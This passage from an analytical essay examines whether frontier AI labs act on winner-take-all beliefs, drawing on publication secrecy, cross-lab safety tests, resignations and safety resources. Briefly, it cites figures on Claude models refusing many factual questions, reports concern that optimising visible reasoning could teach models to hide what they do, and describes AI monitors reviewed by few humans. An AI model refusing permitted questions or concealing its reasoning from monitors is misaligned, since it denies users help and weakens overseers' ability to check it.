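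A limit on perplexity might not slow progress much either. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open models with the same perplexity have been improving about half as fast as the best open models overall. If the same is true of the leading labs, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the leading labs may differ, especially if they respond to the limit by putting all their effort into other kinds of training.

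The proposal is surprising if its supporters have strong winner-take-all beliefs. A shared limit hurts the leading lab most, since everyone else can keep training until they reach it. In the earlier two-player example, a leader with a large value gap should refuse a coordinated slowdown that would end its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have two of the strongest models, so their leaders may not think losing to the other would be so terrible, or they may think the danger is very large. They may also find it easy to support a limit that doesn't bind anyone yet.

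OpenAI appears never to have acted on its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and help it instead. In November 2023, after firing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger, but nothing came of it, and the board doesn't seem to have invoked the promise. OpenAI would give up less under an agreement on shared limits, because it could keep competing.

### What labs stopped publishing

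When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data, training method and computing power. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important of the two, though he expected safety to matter more later. His 2016 email had given a safety reason for becoming less open.

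Google DeepMind also became more secretive. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

OpenAI also had mixed motives for hiding its models' reasoning. Since 2024, its models have written out their reasoning before answering, but users can't see the original text. Pachocki says OpenAI hid it mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good, which could teach models to hide what they are doing. He says the company also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on it. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons when it launched the first of these models.

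Secrecy is weak evidence of winner-take-all beliefs, because ordinary companies also hide expensive research from competitors. A chemical company may guard a manufacturing process for decades without expecting it to bring global dominance.

### What they shared anyway

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more mistakes.

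Each company let a rival publish unflattering results about its models, but neither taught the other how to build a better one. The exercise is therefore consistent with hard competition between the labs, whether or not they believe there will be a permanent winner.

Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark both helped write a September 2026 paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which considers whether progress would speed up or fizzle out once AI did all the research. The answer depends on a number, r, which measures whether better AI adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, and estimates from three areas of AI research put it between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI would be progressing ten times as fast within about a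 year and a half.

The paper also warns that a country could turn "a modest lead" in military research into a decisive one. Arguments for racing often start from this premise, but the paper concludes that governments should learn more about what is happening inside the labs and find ways to constrain an intelligence explosion. Pachocki and Clark signed as individual researchers, and the paper doesn't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to anything.

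The perplexity data are the exception that gave more away to competitors. Pachocki published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. He admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Kaplan then published Anthropic's results "in kind". Rivals could see from the results how far along each lab was, though not how to train a better model.

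This kind of information can either calm a race or start one, as the Cold War examples of Soviet missiles and Sputnik suggest. Pachocki and Kaplan would presumably answer that labs can't agree on limits without knowing where each of them stands.

Labs still choose what to reveal about how much of their AI research they have automated. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) complain in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that these disclosures are voluntary, occasional and in each lab's own units. Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, while OpenAI says that its researchers use 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each day of their own. Nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more.

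### Resignations over competition

Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology, though personal conflicts also played a part. By starting Anthropic, they created another strong competitor. In most of the race models, adding a competitor makes a catastrophe more likely, unless the newcomer is much more careful or persuades the others to be. Anthropic says it wanted to start "a race to the top on safety".

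Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He soon joined Anthropic, so he was still willing to work at a competing lab despite objecting to how OpenAI was competing.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI later that year, called the race itself "a very risky gamble". He argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible can't stop others from cutting corners to catch up. In November 2026, Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

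Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the clearest case of someone leaving over competition. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and a competing lab and, according to Fortune (2026), said both cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on self-improving AI.

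Not every departure belongs on this list, since people also leave for better jobs or because they are tired. By August 2026, OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two people who had led other safety work, but Axios doesn't report why they left.

### Staff and computing power for safety

No frontier lab seems to publish regular figures on its safety staff or the share of its computing power that they use, so it is hard to check whether labs that put winning first put fewer resources into safety, as might be expected. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team over four years. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after Leike and Sutskever left. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, said in August 2024 that the number of people working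 on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to 16. That is one critic's count, and it depends on whose work is classed as AGI safety.

In 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. Unlike the earlier 20% figure, this isn't a fifth of the company's total computing power, and it goes to monitoring rather than to research on how to make models safe. Still, a competitor with weaker monitoring wouldn't need this extra computing power.

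People's time is even scarcer than computing power. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week for possible harm, and people review about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They blame competition for part of the rush to let AI check AI, because a lab that waits for people to check everything falls behind. They also quote an industry prediction that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". This winner-take-all belief gives a lab a direct reason to spend less time on human review, but a lab that only wanted to release its next product on time would have the same reason.

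The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. None of them leads the field, which fits the version of the 2013 race model in which each team knows only its own capability and the weakest take the most risk. But Meta, which was also behind, rose from sixth place to fourth. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral judge, although it gave OpenAI the highest marks for assessing risks.

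### Why a lab's conduct is weak evidence of what its staff believe

These decisions don't show what employees believe, because very few people make them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to protect the company's mission. Some of the company's more than 5,000 employees may have opposed the February change, and others may have wanted to go further. Mills found employees at both leading labs who disagreed with their executives about how dangerous the models were.

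Investors also push labs to grow, whether or not they believe in a permanent winner. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. A shareholder who plans to sell in two years cares whether Anthropic is ahead then, not in thirty years. Under this pressure, a lab whose staff doubt that leads last could behave just like one whose staff hold strong winner-take-all beliefs.

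Staff who disagree can also leave. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees oppose racing and 100 of them resign. The share of opponents falls from 30% to about 22%. If the lab then hires 1,000 people, a tenth of whom oppose racing, the share falls to about 16%. An outsider might conclude that some staff had come to favor racing, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Individuals' actions are better evidence than their employer's, but they are still ambiguous. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger also thought Anthropic was "trying its best", and he stayed.
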